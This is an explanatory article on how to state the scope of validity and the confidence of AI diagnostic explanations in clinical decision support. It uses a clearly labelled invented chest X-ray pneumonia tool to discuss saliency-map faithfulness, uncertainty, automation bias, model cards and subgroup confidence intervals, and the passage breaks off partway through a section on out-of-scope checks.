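# Stating the scope of validity and the confidence level in AI explanations for clinical decision support

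## What scope and confidence statements are, and why a diagnostic explanation needs them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or advice about a particular patient. A simple system might warn that two drugs on a prescription interact. Diagnostic software increasingly relies on artificial intelligence (AI), in which a model trained on thousands of past cases reads an X-ray, a heart tracing or a set of notes and returns the name of a disease. Many such systems also return an explanation, which gives the evidence or reasons for the output as a heat map over the image, a list of influential findings or a written rationale.

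Two further statements can accompany the explanation. A scope statement identifies the patients, inputs and settings for which someone has shown that the output, or its explanation, holds. A confidence statement gives the system's stated probability that its output for this patient is correct. The explanation alone provides neither. For example, a heat map over the right part of the lung doesn't show how often outputs with such maps are correct, or in which patients.

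*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes local explanations, which account for one output or a few, from global explanations, which account for the model as a whole. Logistic regression is a statistical method that gives each patient characteristic a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its list of weights is a global explanation, and the weights multiplied by one patient's values are a local one. A deep neural network has no readable list of this kind, so developers usually run separate software to explain it afterwards. Grad-CAM, a common choice for images, colours each area by how much it contributed to the score. A global explanation may be true of most patients but false for a particular patient, and a local explanation does not justify conclusions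 about the next patient.

### An invented pneumonia tool

A hypothetical tool looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments. It takes one frontal X-ray and returns "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a confidence figure, a heat map and one line of written reasons. Its developers tested it on patients aged 18 and over in the emergency departments of three hospitals. For a 60-year-old man with a cough and a fever, the screen shows pneumonia at 85% confidence, a red area over the lower right lung, and the words "dense patch, right lower lobe".

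A busy doctor may read that screen as a single message, but it contains four claims: the output is right, the explanation reflects how the model reached it, this kind of explanation is valid for patients like this one, and the system's confidence is high. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

Suppose the dense patch is a collapsed piece of lung with no infection. The output is then wrong, even though the heat map correctly marks the pixels that raised the score, the man is the sort of patient the developers tested the system on, and confidence is high. This can happen without any malfunction. If the confidence figure is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right, 15 in every 100 outputs at 85% confidence are wrong.

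Doctors might hope to catch such errors by looking at the map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested that hope. They trained two image classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital and ran them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false. For each flag they computed how far the heat map concentrated on the chest:

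E = (share of the heat inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

An evenly spread map has E = 1. If sensible-looking maps accompanied right answers, correct flags would have higher E than wrong ones. At the training hospital, a correct flag from the convolutional network (the standard design for images) had higher E than a wrong one 48% of the time, which is about chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct flag 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the same network's correct flags had higher E 62% of the time, so the map carried some information, but confidence still separated correct flags from wrong ones better.

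For this type of network, part of the reason is algebra. The network averages its final grid of image features over all positions and then applies a set of weights, so the map values M for a disease add up to its score:

sum of M over the grid = H × W × (z − b)

Here H and W are the grid's height and width, z is the score, and b is a constant. The map shows how the evidence already summed in the score is distributed across the image, so it does not provide an independent check on the score. That distribution could still have revealed errors, but confident false positives, like confident true positives, rest on strong evidence in the chest.

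Suppose instead that the man does have pneumonia and the written explanation cites the patch, but his enlarged heart pushed the hypothetical tool's score over the threshold. The output is right, the patient is within scope and confidence is high, but the explanation is false. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy". Real models do rely on unrelated disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one finding at a time to real X-rays that had shown none, and every model they tested also predicted higher probabilities of other diseases. Even in Ark+, the model that relied least on such shortcuts, an added lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The generator often added an enlarged heart unprompted, but that hardly explains a pattern seen across all the findings.

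Next, a junior doctor runs a five-year-old's X-ray through the invented tool. It returns pneumonia at 90%, the map accurately marks the patch behind that score, and the child does have pneumonia. Even so, nobody had shown that such a patch means pneumonia in a five-year-old. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial tool for adults on the X-rays of 958 children. They suspect that the shadow of the thymus, a gland that is large in small children, can be mistaken for an enlarged heart. In a four-year-old with a malformation of the chest wall, the tool marked the right place but mislabelled it as fluid around the lung and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus).

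Finally, the system's output may be uncertain even when nothing is wrong. If an early pneumonia leaves a faint patch and the invented tool gives it 55%, that output is correct. A doctor would be wrong to read the 55% as a software fault or as "probably nothing".

### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four requirements for a system that is meant to explain itself:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
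- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The first condition is deliberately weak: even a wrong or unintelligible explanation satisfies it. The next two rule out such explanations. All three assume that the system is working on the kind of case it was built for, and only the fourth drops that assumption. Even together, the four conditions allow a wrong answer, as the case of the man with the collapsed lung segment shows.

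A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways. First, the query may lie outside its domain. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should reply that it can find no bird. Second, the query may be within the domain but the system's confidence may be too low, as when a photograph of a bird is too blurred to show the species. For the invented tool, an X-ray of a hand would be outside the domain, and a chest X-ray blurred by the patient's movement would be within it but leave confidence too low.

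Scope and confidence need separate checks, because confidence can be high on a case outside the tool's scope. One of Agarwal and colleagues' patients was a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib. The adult tool, which calls a finding positive at 15 points out of 100, gave the area 73 and labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, because it has no category for a rib tumour. A rule that withheld low-scoring answers would still have shown this one. When NIST published its principles, Phillips and colleagues had found so little work on knowledge limits that they left them out of their review of evaluation methods.

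### Doubt in the data and doubt in the model

A confidence of 60% can have different causes, and the clinician's next step depends on the cause. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) uses the standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the patient's data, because of biological variation, measurement noise, or diseases that look alike on imaging. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, because it was trained on too few similar cases or is too simple to capture the pattern.

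Suppose the invented tool consists of four networks, trained separately, and the screen shows their average. One patient has heart failure, with fluid in the lungs that could hide an infection, and all four networks give 60%. Another had a lung removed years ago. Two networks give 95%, two give 25%, and the average is again 60%. A common way to separate the two kinds of doubt uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a coin toss):

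entropy of the average = average of the entropies (aleatoric) + remainder (epistemic)

The left-hand side is 0.97 bits for both patients. With heart failure, each network's own entropy is also 0.97, so the remainder is zero. Both networks give the same prediction, and the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous picture. With the missing lung, the separate entropies are 0.29 and 0.81, which average 0.55, and the remaining 0.42 bits measure how far the networks disagree. A single figure of 60% doesn't show this difference, and according to Hekler and Buettner, most clinical AI systems show a single figure. They add that heat maps meant to mark doubtful regions often reflect gaps in the model, which clinicians mistake for medical complexity.

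For aleatoric doubt, they advise managing the risk and accepting the variability. Epistemic doubt calls for more data, an expert's opinion or no automated decision. So the doctor should disregard the 60% for the one-lung patient and send the X-ray to a radiologist. For the patient with heart failure, the 60% is a fair summary of what the X-ray can show, and the doctor can weigh the risks of treating or look for information that the X-ray lacks.

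That last option shows why the usual description of aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" is misleading in clinical practice. More cases of the same kind will not reduce it, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can, for example with a CT scan or a blood test. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* also counts a signal ruined by a disconnected lead as aleatoric, and a clinician can fix that by reattaching the lead and recording again.

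Theorists go further and doubt the division itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the usual view contradictory. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance in one model but predictable in another that includes the coin's physical state, so the label depends on the model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet cannot be removed by any amount of data from the setting where the system works, although one observation obtained another way removes it. As a rough parallel, suppose the invented tool's three hospitals send all one-lung patients straight to a chest ward. The tool would learn nothing about these patients from a million more emergency X-rays, but it might from the ward's films.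 The distinction may still help a doctor, but these papers suggest it is better to ask what observation would resolve the uncertainty, and who can get it, than to ask which kind it is.

### Following the advice and overruling it

Scope and confidence statements are meant to help clinicians follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. It fails when clinicians follow a wrong output or overrule a right one. All four cases below use the invented tool.

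| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the tool finds a pneumonia and the doctor treats it | Under-reliance: the tool finds a pneumonia and the doctor sends the patient home |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the tool calls a collapsed lung segment pneumonia and the doctor prescribes antibiotics | Appropriate reliance: the doctor doubts the tool, orders a CT scan and finds the collapse |

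The total number of appropriate decisions can overstate how well a clinician judges a tool's advice. If a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who always follows it makes 90 appropriate decisions without exercising any judgement, and over-relies on it in the other ten. A study of reliance therefore has to report separately how often clinicians rejected right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

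Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself, which leads to over-reliance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, writes that the output anchors the clinician's judgement and that the clinician defers to it when the two disagree. Teaching doctors about AI does not eliminate this bias. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the chatbot's suggestions for one group. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. The trial compared flawed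 advice with sound advice and had no group without AI, so it does not show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done alone.

Doctors need some indication of which outputs to doubt, because being equally sceptical of all of them would only replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, guidance for the National Health Service based partly on interviews with clinicians, compares AI with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is poor, with a false positive rate of 75% and a false negative rate of 15% by the guidance's figures, but doctors use it sensibly because its errors stay roughly constant across broad groups of patients. An AI system's errors depend on features of the data that are often unknown, and its performance can drop sharply at the edge of its scope, a property known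 as brittleness. A single accuracy figure learned in advance is therefore not enough, and the guidance concludes that clinicians must judge how far to trust the output for each patient.

Confidence does carry some of the information they need. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, the share of false flags fell from 57% to 42%. When they kept the half with the most plausible heat maps, it fell to 50%. The gain from using confidence is modest and depends on how the developers compute it. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, which argues for showing clinicians a model's knowledge boundaries case by case, warns that several standard methods don't guarantee that their scores track the evidence.

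### Is validation enough?

Some scholars think this attention to individual outputs is misplaced. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls their position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using an AI device's output if the device has passed the safety and reliability standards that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Doctors prescribe many drugs because randomised trials support their use, even though nobody has worked out their mechanism after decades of research. On the opposing Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if an explanation lets her understand why the system produced it.

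Defenders of validation raise two good objections to explanations. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there, so the doctor fills the gap, probably with what she would have looked for herself. And software that explains a model after the fact produces a rationale that may not match how the model works. Holm answers the first objection by proposing text alongside the map. He answers the second by comparing these explanations to the ideal gas law, which is also false in detail but explains real gases well enough to be useful. The analogy is generous, because physicists know when the gas law breaks down, and Holm concedes that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

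The stronger argument for explanation concerns the patient. Holm takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it ranked this option above the others, so they have little to deliberate about. Holm limits the claim to decisions that doctor and patient ought to share, and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough elsewhere. By that standard, an explanation matters less for the invented pneumonia tool than for the breast cancer system, since few patients in an emergency department want to deliberate over whether a patch is pneumonia.

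Patients' wishes do not settle the dispute. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey in which 58% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was more than 98% accurate. They also cite a British citizens' jury study in which 86% to 92% chose accuracy over explanation in healthcare when they had to pick one.

The Validation View needs statements of scope and confidence, whichever side is right about explanations. A drug that has passed its trials comes with a label that gives the condition, the dose, the ages and the patients who must not take it, and a doctor who ignores the label can no longer cite the trials as support. An equivalent label for an AI system would state who was in the validation study and how often outputs like this one proved right. The comparison with drugs also assumes evidence that is mostly missing. Hekler and Buettner report that 22 of 521 AI devices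 authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been through a randomised trial.

### Validated in whom?

Children are a clear test of whether validation extends to new patients, because developers train chest X-ray systems almost entirely on adults. According to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, children account for less than 1% of the images in NIH ChestX-ray14, a major public collection, and about 3% in PadChest. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran adult systems on children without adapting them. Eighteen reported a loss of performance. One pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in children. (The AUC is the chance that a system scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) But a system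 for thyroid nodules scored 0.91 to 0.93 in children, close to its adult results. A system's accuracy is unknown for patients outside its scope, though it may turn out to be adequate.

A tool that performs well on average can also perform much worse for some patients. The commercial tool that Agarwal and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.94 across 958 children, but it correctly cleared 90% of healthy X-rays at ages 7 to 14 and only 74% at ages 2 to 6. Raising the cut-off from the maker's adult setting of 15 points to 44.5, the best setting for these children, increased the share of healthy X-rays correctly cleared from 82% to 92% but reduced the share of disease caught from 88% to 80%.

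Adults at another hospital can be out of scope in the same way. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their convolutional network at Stanford, using the cut-offs from the training hospital, it still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema) above those without it, with an AUC of 0.83. But the share of oedema cases it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%, a drop that a hospital checking only the AUC would have missed.

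## Writing down the cases in which the system and its explanation hold

A hospital can foresee a failure like the missed oedema at Stanford only if the developers have written down where, and on whom, they tested the system. Developers usually do this in a model card, a short document that states a model's intended use, training data, tested performance and limits. The *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and vendors, has fields for the main users, the targeted patient population, "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases", known risks, version and release date. In its instructions, CHAI (2024) leaves the vendor's or hospital's developers to write the card and suggests that buyers use it in procurement. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page links to a public registry and a completed card for a tool that looks for bleeding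 inside the skull. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts of this kind about predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). However, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a rule finalised in October 2026 ends the model card requirement.

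Even when a form has the right fields, developers need to know how to fill them in. Filling them in takes several steps, which the invented pneumonia tool can illustrate.

### From the test data to a usable sentence

Developers start by stating the task and the user. The hypothetical tool gives its output to the emergency doctor who ordered the X-ray, before the radiologist's report arrives. If a hospital used the same model to sort the radiologists' queue, a missed pneumonia would only delay a reading. An emergency doctor who relies on the tool may send home a patient whose pneumonia it missed. A detection rate that is good enough for sorting the queue may be too low for the emergency doctor, so performance figures mean little without a stated task.

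The next item is a list of the validation data: how many patients, of what ages, at which sites, on what equipment, between which dates, and how the developers established the true diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues give such a list for their three test sets, and it shows how much sets of chest X-rays can differ. The median age was 48 at the US training hospital and 62 at Stanford. The beam entered from the front, as it usually does when a patient is too ill to stand, in 38% of X-rays at the training hospital, 84% at Stanford and none in Hanoi. The list also shows where data are missing. The Stanford ages and beam directions come from 202 of the 720 X-rays, and the Hanoi files record an age for only 468 of 3,000, so any result by age in Hanoi would rest on about a sixth of the patients. The list omits dates and equipment makers, which a hospital would want before comparing its own X-rays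 with these.

The source of the diagnoses affects every figure that follows. At the training hospital, software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, whereas panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that some of the "false" flags at the training hospital are real findings that the extracted labels missed.

The list should also include the cut-off, because a cut-off carried over from another hospital can raise the detection rate as well as lower it. The second classifier, a vision transformer (a newer network design), detected 70% of collapsed areas of lung at Stanford, compared with 50% at the training hospital.

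### Ninety per cent of fifty and ninety per cent of ten

Suppose the invented tool's validation included 400 adults with pneumonia, and the tool detected the disease in 360 of them, or 90%. The rate was also 90% among patients aged 80 and over (45 of 50) and among patients with lung fibrosis, or scarring (9 of 10). But one more miss would have lowered the rate to 88% in the older patients and to 80% in those with fibrosis.

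A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved such a result. The method that produces it gives ranges that contain the true rate in about 95 studies out of 100. For a proportion from a small group, Wilson's formula works well:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of patients with pneumonia in the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 of 10 patients, the centre is 79% and the half-width is 19 points, so the interval runs from 60% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper end of 109%. Wilson's formula avoids such results by pulling the centre towards 50% when there are few patients.

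| Group (invented tool) | Pneumonias detected | 95% interval | What the developers may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults tested | 360 of 400 | 87–93% | Detects about nine in ten |
| Aged 80 and over | 45 of 50 | 79–96% | Detects most, but may miss one in five |
| Lung fibrosis | 9 of 10 | 60–98% | Nothing about the rate; report the count |
| One lung removed | None tested | None | Untested |
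| Under 18 | None tested | None | Untested; do not use |

The developers can't claim that the tool works as well in patients over 80 as in younger adults, because a true detection rate of 80% would also fit the data. For patients with fibrosis, the data fit both an excellent tool and one that misses four pneumonias in ten. Even if the tool had detected 10 of 10, the confidence interval would still start at 72%, which is too low to support the claim. To raise the lower end to 85% with an observed rate of 90%, the developers would need about 200 pneumonias in patients with fibrosis. If one in ten such patients who come for an X-ray has pneumonia, the developers would have to test the tool on 2,000 of them.

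Real test sets have the same problem. Chapagai and colleagues had 19 pneumonia cases at Stanford. A tool that caught 17 of them would have a confidence interval for sensitivity of 69% to 97%. They left out findings with fewer than ten positive X-rays at a site, which is a sensible minimum, but the fibrosis row shows that ten is far too few to support a claim.

The developers also need the same table for patients without pneumonia, since a tool can catch every case in a subgroup by flagging everybody. They have to count patients rather than X-rays, because repeat X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. The training hospital's 21,834 test X-rays came from 6,161 patients, and Chapagai and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling patients. If the developers report 20 subgroups, they should expect about one of the intervals to miss its true rate, so they should collect more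 data on a single bad subgroup before trying to explain it.

An interval of this kind accounts for chance variation in which patients were sampled from the same three emergency departments. It does not cover moving the classifier to another hospital, which caused the oedema failure.

The result then has to become something a doctor can apply to the patient in front of her. For the invented tool it might read:

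> Version 2.1 is for adults having a frontal chest X-ray in an emergency department. At three hospitals in 2023–2024, it detected 90% (87–93%) of pneumonias overall and 90% (79–96%) in patients aged 80 and over. The developers had data on only ten pneumonias in patients with lung fibrosis. They have not tested it in patients under 18, in patients with one lung, or at this hospital.

The doctor can check every condition from the notes or at the bedside. A condition such as "valid for images similar to the training data" would be useless to her, because she has never seen the training data and only software can compare an image with it.

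### Why LIME and SHAP hold only near one case

All of this concerns the output, but the explanation also needs its own scope statement, which is harder to write. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2021 that standard measures existed for the accuracy of decisions, while researchers were still developing them for the accuracy of explanations.

Two common methods show the difficulty. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the patient's input, runs each through the model, and fits a weighted sum of the input features to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. For an image, it makes the copies by hiding regions. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per explanation. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a baseline score and divides the difference between the baseline and the patient's score among the input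 features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when the software adds that feature, across the possible orders of adding the features.

Both describe the model around one input. Suppose the invented tool computes its score from a list of findings. For the 60-year-old man with the dense patch it gives 85%, and without the patch it would give 15%, so the patch adds 70 points. In a patient with heart failure, whose lungs are already hazy, it gives 60% with a patch and 55% without. A doctor who applies the 70 points to the second patient overestimates the patch's effect by 65 points, although the explanation for the first patient was accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who published LIME in 2016, called this problem "unclear coverage" in *Anchors* (2018). Their example was a model that judges whether a review is favourable. The word "not" raises the score in "not bad",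 and a reader might wrongly expect it to do the same in "not good".

The numbers also depend on choices that the screen rarely shows. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that all of them depend on assumptions. A method has to compare the patient's image with a baseline, and in one study they cite, changing the baseline from an all-zero image to an average one reversed the sign of most features' contributions. In another, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Such a disagreement need not mean that one method is broken, because methods with different baselines measure different things. Sarpong and Commey advise checking whether the baselines differ before reporting a disagreement.

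Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for researchers, and most of it would serve as an explanation's scope statement. For the invented tool's heat map, the developers would record which score the map explains, how large its regions are, how the software smoothed and coloured it, what baseline it used, which tests it passed and where it is known to fail. Sarpong and Commey also list claims that no standard method supports without strong further assumptions, such as that a feature caused the output or that it matters more than another for the disease itself.

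### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues' own remedy was to replace the weights with an if-then rule, which they called an anchor. A rule has an explicit boundary, so the reader can see whether the next case falls inside it. Two figures accompany each rule A:

precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ]

coverage(A) = P[ z satisfies A ]

Here f is the model, x is the case it has just classified, and z is a case drawn from a chosen pool. The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round, the software samples cases that satisfy the candidate rules, runs them through the model to estimate each rule's precision, and keeps the ten best rules. The software returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach the target precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%.

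A hypothetical rule for the pneumonia tool is that it outputs "pneumonia" if an X-ray shows a dense patch in one lower lobe and a heart of normal size. If the rule has 12% coverage and 96% precision, 120 of 1,000 X-rays from the emergency department satisfy it, and the tool outputs "pneumonia" for about 115 of those. The rule gives no information about the other 880.

The formula for precision uses only the model's outputs, not the true diagnosis, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of these patients have pneumonia, though a doctor could easily read it that way. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search, likewise defines precision as how reliably a rule preserves the model's prediction. Suppose 90 of the 120 patients have pneumonia. The rule then matches the tool's prediction 96% of the time and the true diagnosis 75% of the time, with an interval of 67% to 82% for the second figure. A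 tool that called every collapsed lung segment pneumonia could have an anchor with 100% precision. Developers who show an anchor to clinicians should therefore print both figures, or at least say what the first one measures.

In early tests, none of which involved doctors or diagnosis, anchors usually led to more accurate predictions of a model's output than LIME explanations did, but they covered fewer cases. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied an explanation to new rows in three data tables. Simulated users with anchors predicted the output correctly 93% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for those who applied LIME weights everywhere, but the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of the rows. In a study of 26 students who knew some machine learning, those who had seen one anchor for an income-prediction model were right every time they made a prediction,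 compared with 68% of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. However, the anchor group made predictions in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. For a model that predicted reoffending, both groups scored 98% after one explanation, and for the income model, students did slightly worse with two anchors than with two LIME explanations.

Anchors are also least useful near the model's decision boundary, where a doctor most wants help. Almost any change there flips the output, so the rule has to specify nearly every feature. When the income model gave one man a 57% chance of a high salary, the anchor had nine conditions. Images add a further difficulty because the software makes its sample cases by pasting other pictures around the regions it keeps, which gave Ribeiro and colleagues images of beagles under water. For the invented tool, this would produce images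 of chests that no patient has, so developers should measure coverage and precision on real X-rays instead.

### Does the heat map reflect the model, and does it find the disease?

Heat maps need separate results for whether they show what the model used and whether they mark the disease. A map can accurately show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, or it can highlight the disease even though that area had little effect on the model's score.

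*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, reviews the main tests of whether a map reflects the model. One test scrambles the model's learned weights. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on them. Another removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. Several methods did little better than a random ranking on this test. A third test, which takes less computation, hides regions in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's score falls. The result depends on the size of the regions, what fills them and which diagnosis the tester tracks, so a reported "faithfulness score" means little without those details.

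Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed the scrambling test. After the researchers reset the final layer of the convolutional network, the new maps had an average correlation of 0.03 with the old ones. This test is easy to pass, however, and the same maps did not separate right flags from wrong ones.

Some newer systems do worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. A common explanation for these models colours the image by attention, or how heavily the model weights each part. The researchers covered the 256 squares of each X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. If the attention map were faithful, the squares with the most attention would produce the largest shifts. In three versions of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, the correlation was slightly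 negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect to explain. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were about +0.06, which is no more useful. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest current systems.

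Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that an explanation can hold on one dataset but not on another. On images from Hanoi, hiding the area a radiologist had marked changed the answers of a chest X-ray model much more than hiding a random area of the same size. On images from Spain, there was no clear difference.

Researchers can more easily measure whether the map finds the disease. At Stanford, the hottest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, while other radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The map's hit rate varied widely, with 96% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5% for thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

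Even the 96% may be less impressive than it looks, because hearts are always in about the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared the boxes drawn from heat maps with boxes of the same size in other positions, including the centre of the image. A box in a fixed position found every enlarged heart by a lenient measure of overlap. On the images from the US training hospital, two standard kinds of heat map beat the moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings. Three radiologists beat the moved boxes for four to seven, so the test is hard but can be passed. Qiu also built a map that overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes in some comparisons, but it was the least faithful of the three maps to what the classifier used. Improving one property can worsen the other, so a developer who reports only overlap has not shown that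 the map explains the classifier's output.

The developers of the invented tool would need their own outlines, because the Stanford set has none for pneumonia. The scope statement could then include this line: "In 200 pneumonias, the map's hottest point lay inside the radiologists' outline in 120 (60%; 95% confidence interval 53–67%); a fixed point in the right lower lung lay inside it in 70." A doctor could use this line, together with the result of a hiding test, to judge roughly how much weight to give the red area.

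### Three promises

A statement of scope goes out of date, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes that developers make three explicit promises to a health system:

- Reliability: stated probabilities match outcomes. The evidence is overall accuracy and a measure of calibration.
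- Scope and equity: the developers state whom the system is for and show that it performs consistently across relevant subgroups. The evidence is accuracy and calibration for each subgroup.
- Shift and uncertainty: when inputs differ from the training data, uncertainty rises and the system passes cases to a human. The evidence includes how often it withholds an answer.

The contract covers governance and does not settle legal liability. The vendor produces the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year, at each model update and whenever the mix of patients changes. If a figure departs materially from the level validated at deployment, the health system can demand recalibration or retraining, rewrite the model card to exclude a subgroup, or suspend the tool. Kelly illustrates the scheme with a prototype that screens referrals to a Danish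 online mental health service, using data from 1,068 patients. Cases more uncertain than 95% of the validation set could, for example, go to a clinician.

The proposal is useful because it links a figure to an action, which an ordinary model card does not do. Its weak point is the threshold. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted limit, and suggests that a breach could mean a statistically significant rise in calibration error. Such a rule protects large groups much better than small ones. If the invented tool's detection rate in patients with fibrosis fell from 9 of 10 to 6 of 10 the following year, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.30, and the rule would not flag the drop. For small groups, the health system would do better to agree in advance on a minimum acceptable rate and treat the tool as untested until the whole interval for its detection rate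 lies above that minimum.

The three promises also cover only the system's output, not its explanations. Kelly treats interpretability as a way to encourage clinicians to engage with a system, and validation as the basis for deciding whether a hospital should deploy it. A tool could meet all three promises and still show misleading heat maps, so a hospital that displays explanations should add a promise about them, with the hiding and location tests as evidence.

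### How scope statements go wrong

The easiest mistake is to copy the scope from the marketing claim. A developer might take "pneumonia detection in adults" from the invented tool's brochure and paste it into the card's field for the targeted population. That field records whom the tool is for, which is a wider group than the people it has been shown to work in. The claim covers adults on hospital wards, adults with one lung and adults at every other hospital, although the tool has not been shown to work in any of these groups. A buyer can catch this by asking how many patients the tool was tested on in each group that the card names.

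Percentages for small subgroups can also mislead. A card that lists "fibrosis: 90%" alongside "all adults: 90%" may do more harm than one that omits fibrosis, because a doctor will read the figure as reassurance. Kelly concedes that groups defined by several characteristics, such as women over 80 with fibrosis, may be too small to analyse at all. Pooling results from several hospitals can help if the tool behaves similarly in each. Where pooling can't help, the card should give the count and omit the percentage.

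Finally, developers update the model and keep the old card. Suppose version 2.2 of the invented tool, retrained on more data, detects 92% of pneumonias overall but only 40 of the 50 in patients aged 80 and over. The interval for that group falls from 79–96% to 67–89%, even though overall detection improves. Changing the cut-off without retraining also changes which patients are missed, as Agarwal and colleagues' results in children showed. The heat map needs retesting as well, since a retrained model may rely on different parts of the image. The version number in CHAI's template helps only if the hospital checks that it matches the software in use.

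## Recognising a patient outside the scope and deciding whether to withhold an answer

Even with an accurate, up-to-date card, a junior doctor may run a five-year-old's X-ray through the hypothetical pneumonia tool. A doctor who remembers the card can notice that the patient is a child, but she can't see that the X-ray machine has a new setting. Developers can therefore make the software run its own checks before it shows a result, first applying simple rules and then comparing the image with the training data.

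### Rules on the patient, the image and the machine

A rule compares a recorded fact with the scope statement. The hypothetical tool might use these:

| Check (invented tool) | Where the software finds the fact | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is 18 or over | Patient record | No result |
| Age is present | Patient record | No result until somebody enters it |
| Frontal chest view | Header of the image file | No result |
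| Machine and settings are among those tested | Header of the image file | No result; message to the safety officer |
| File is complete, image is sharp and uncropped | The image itself | Request for a new X-ray |
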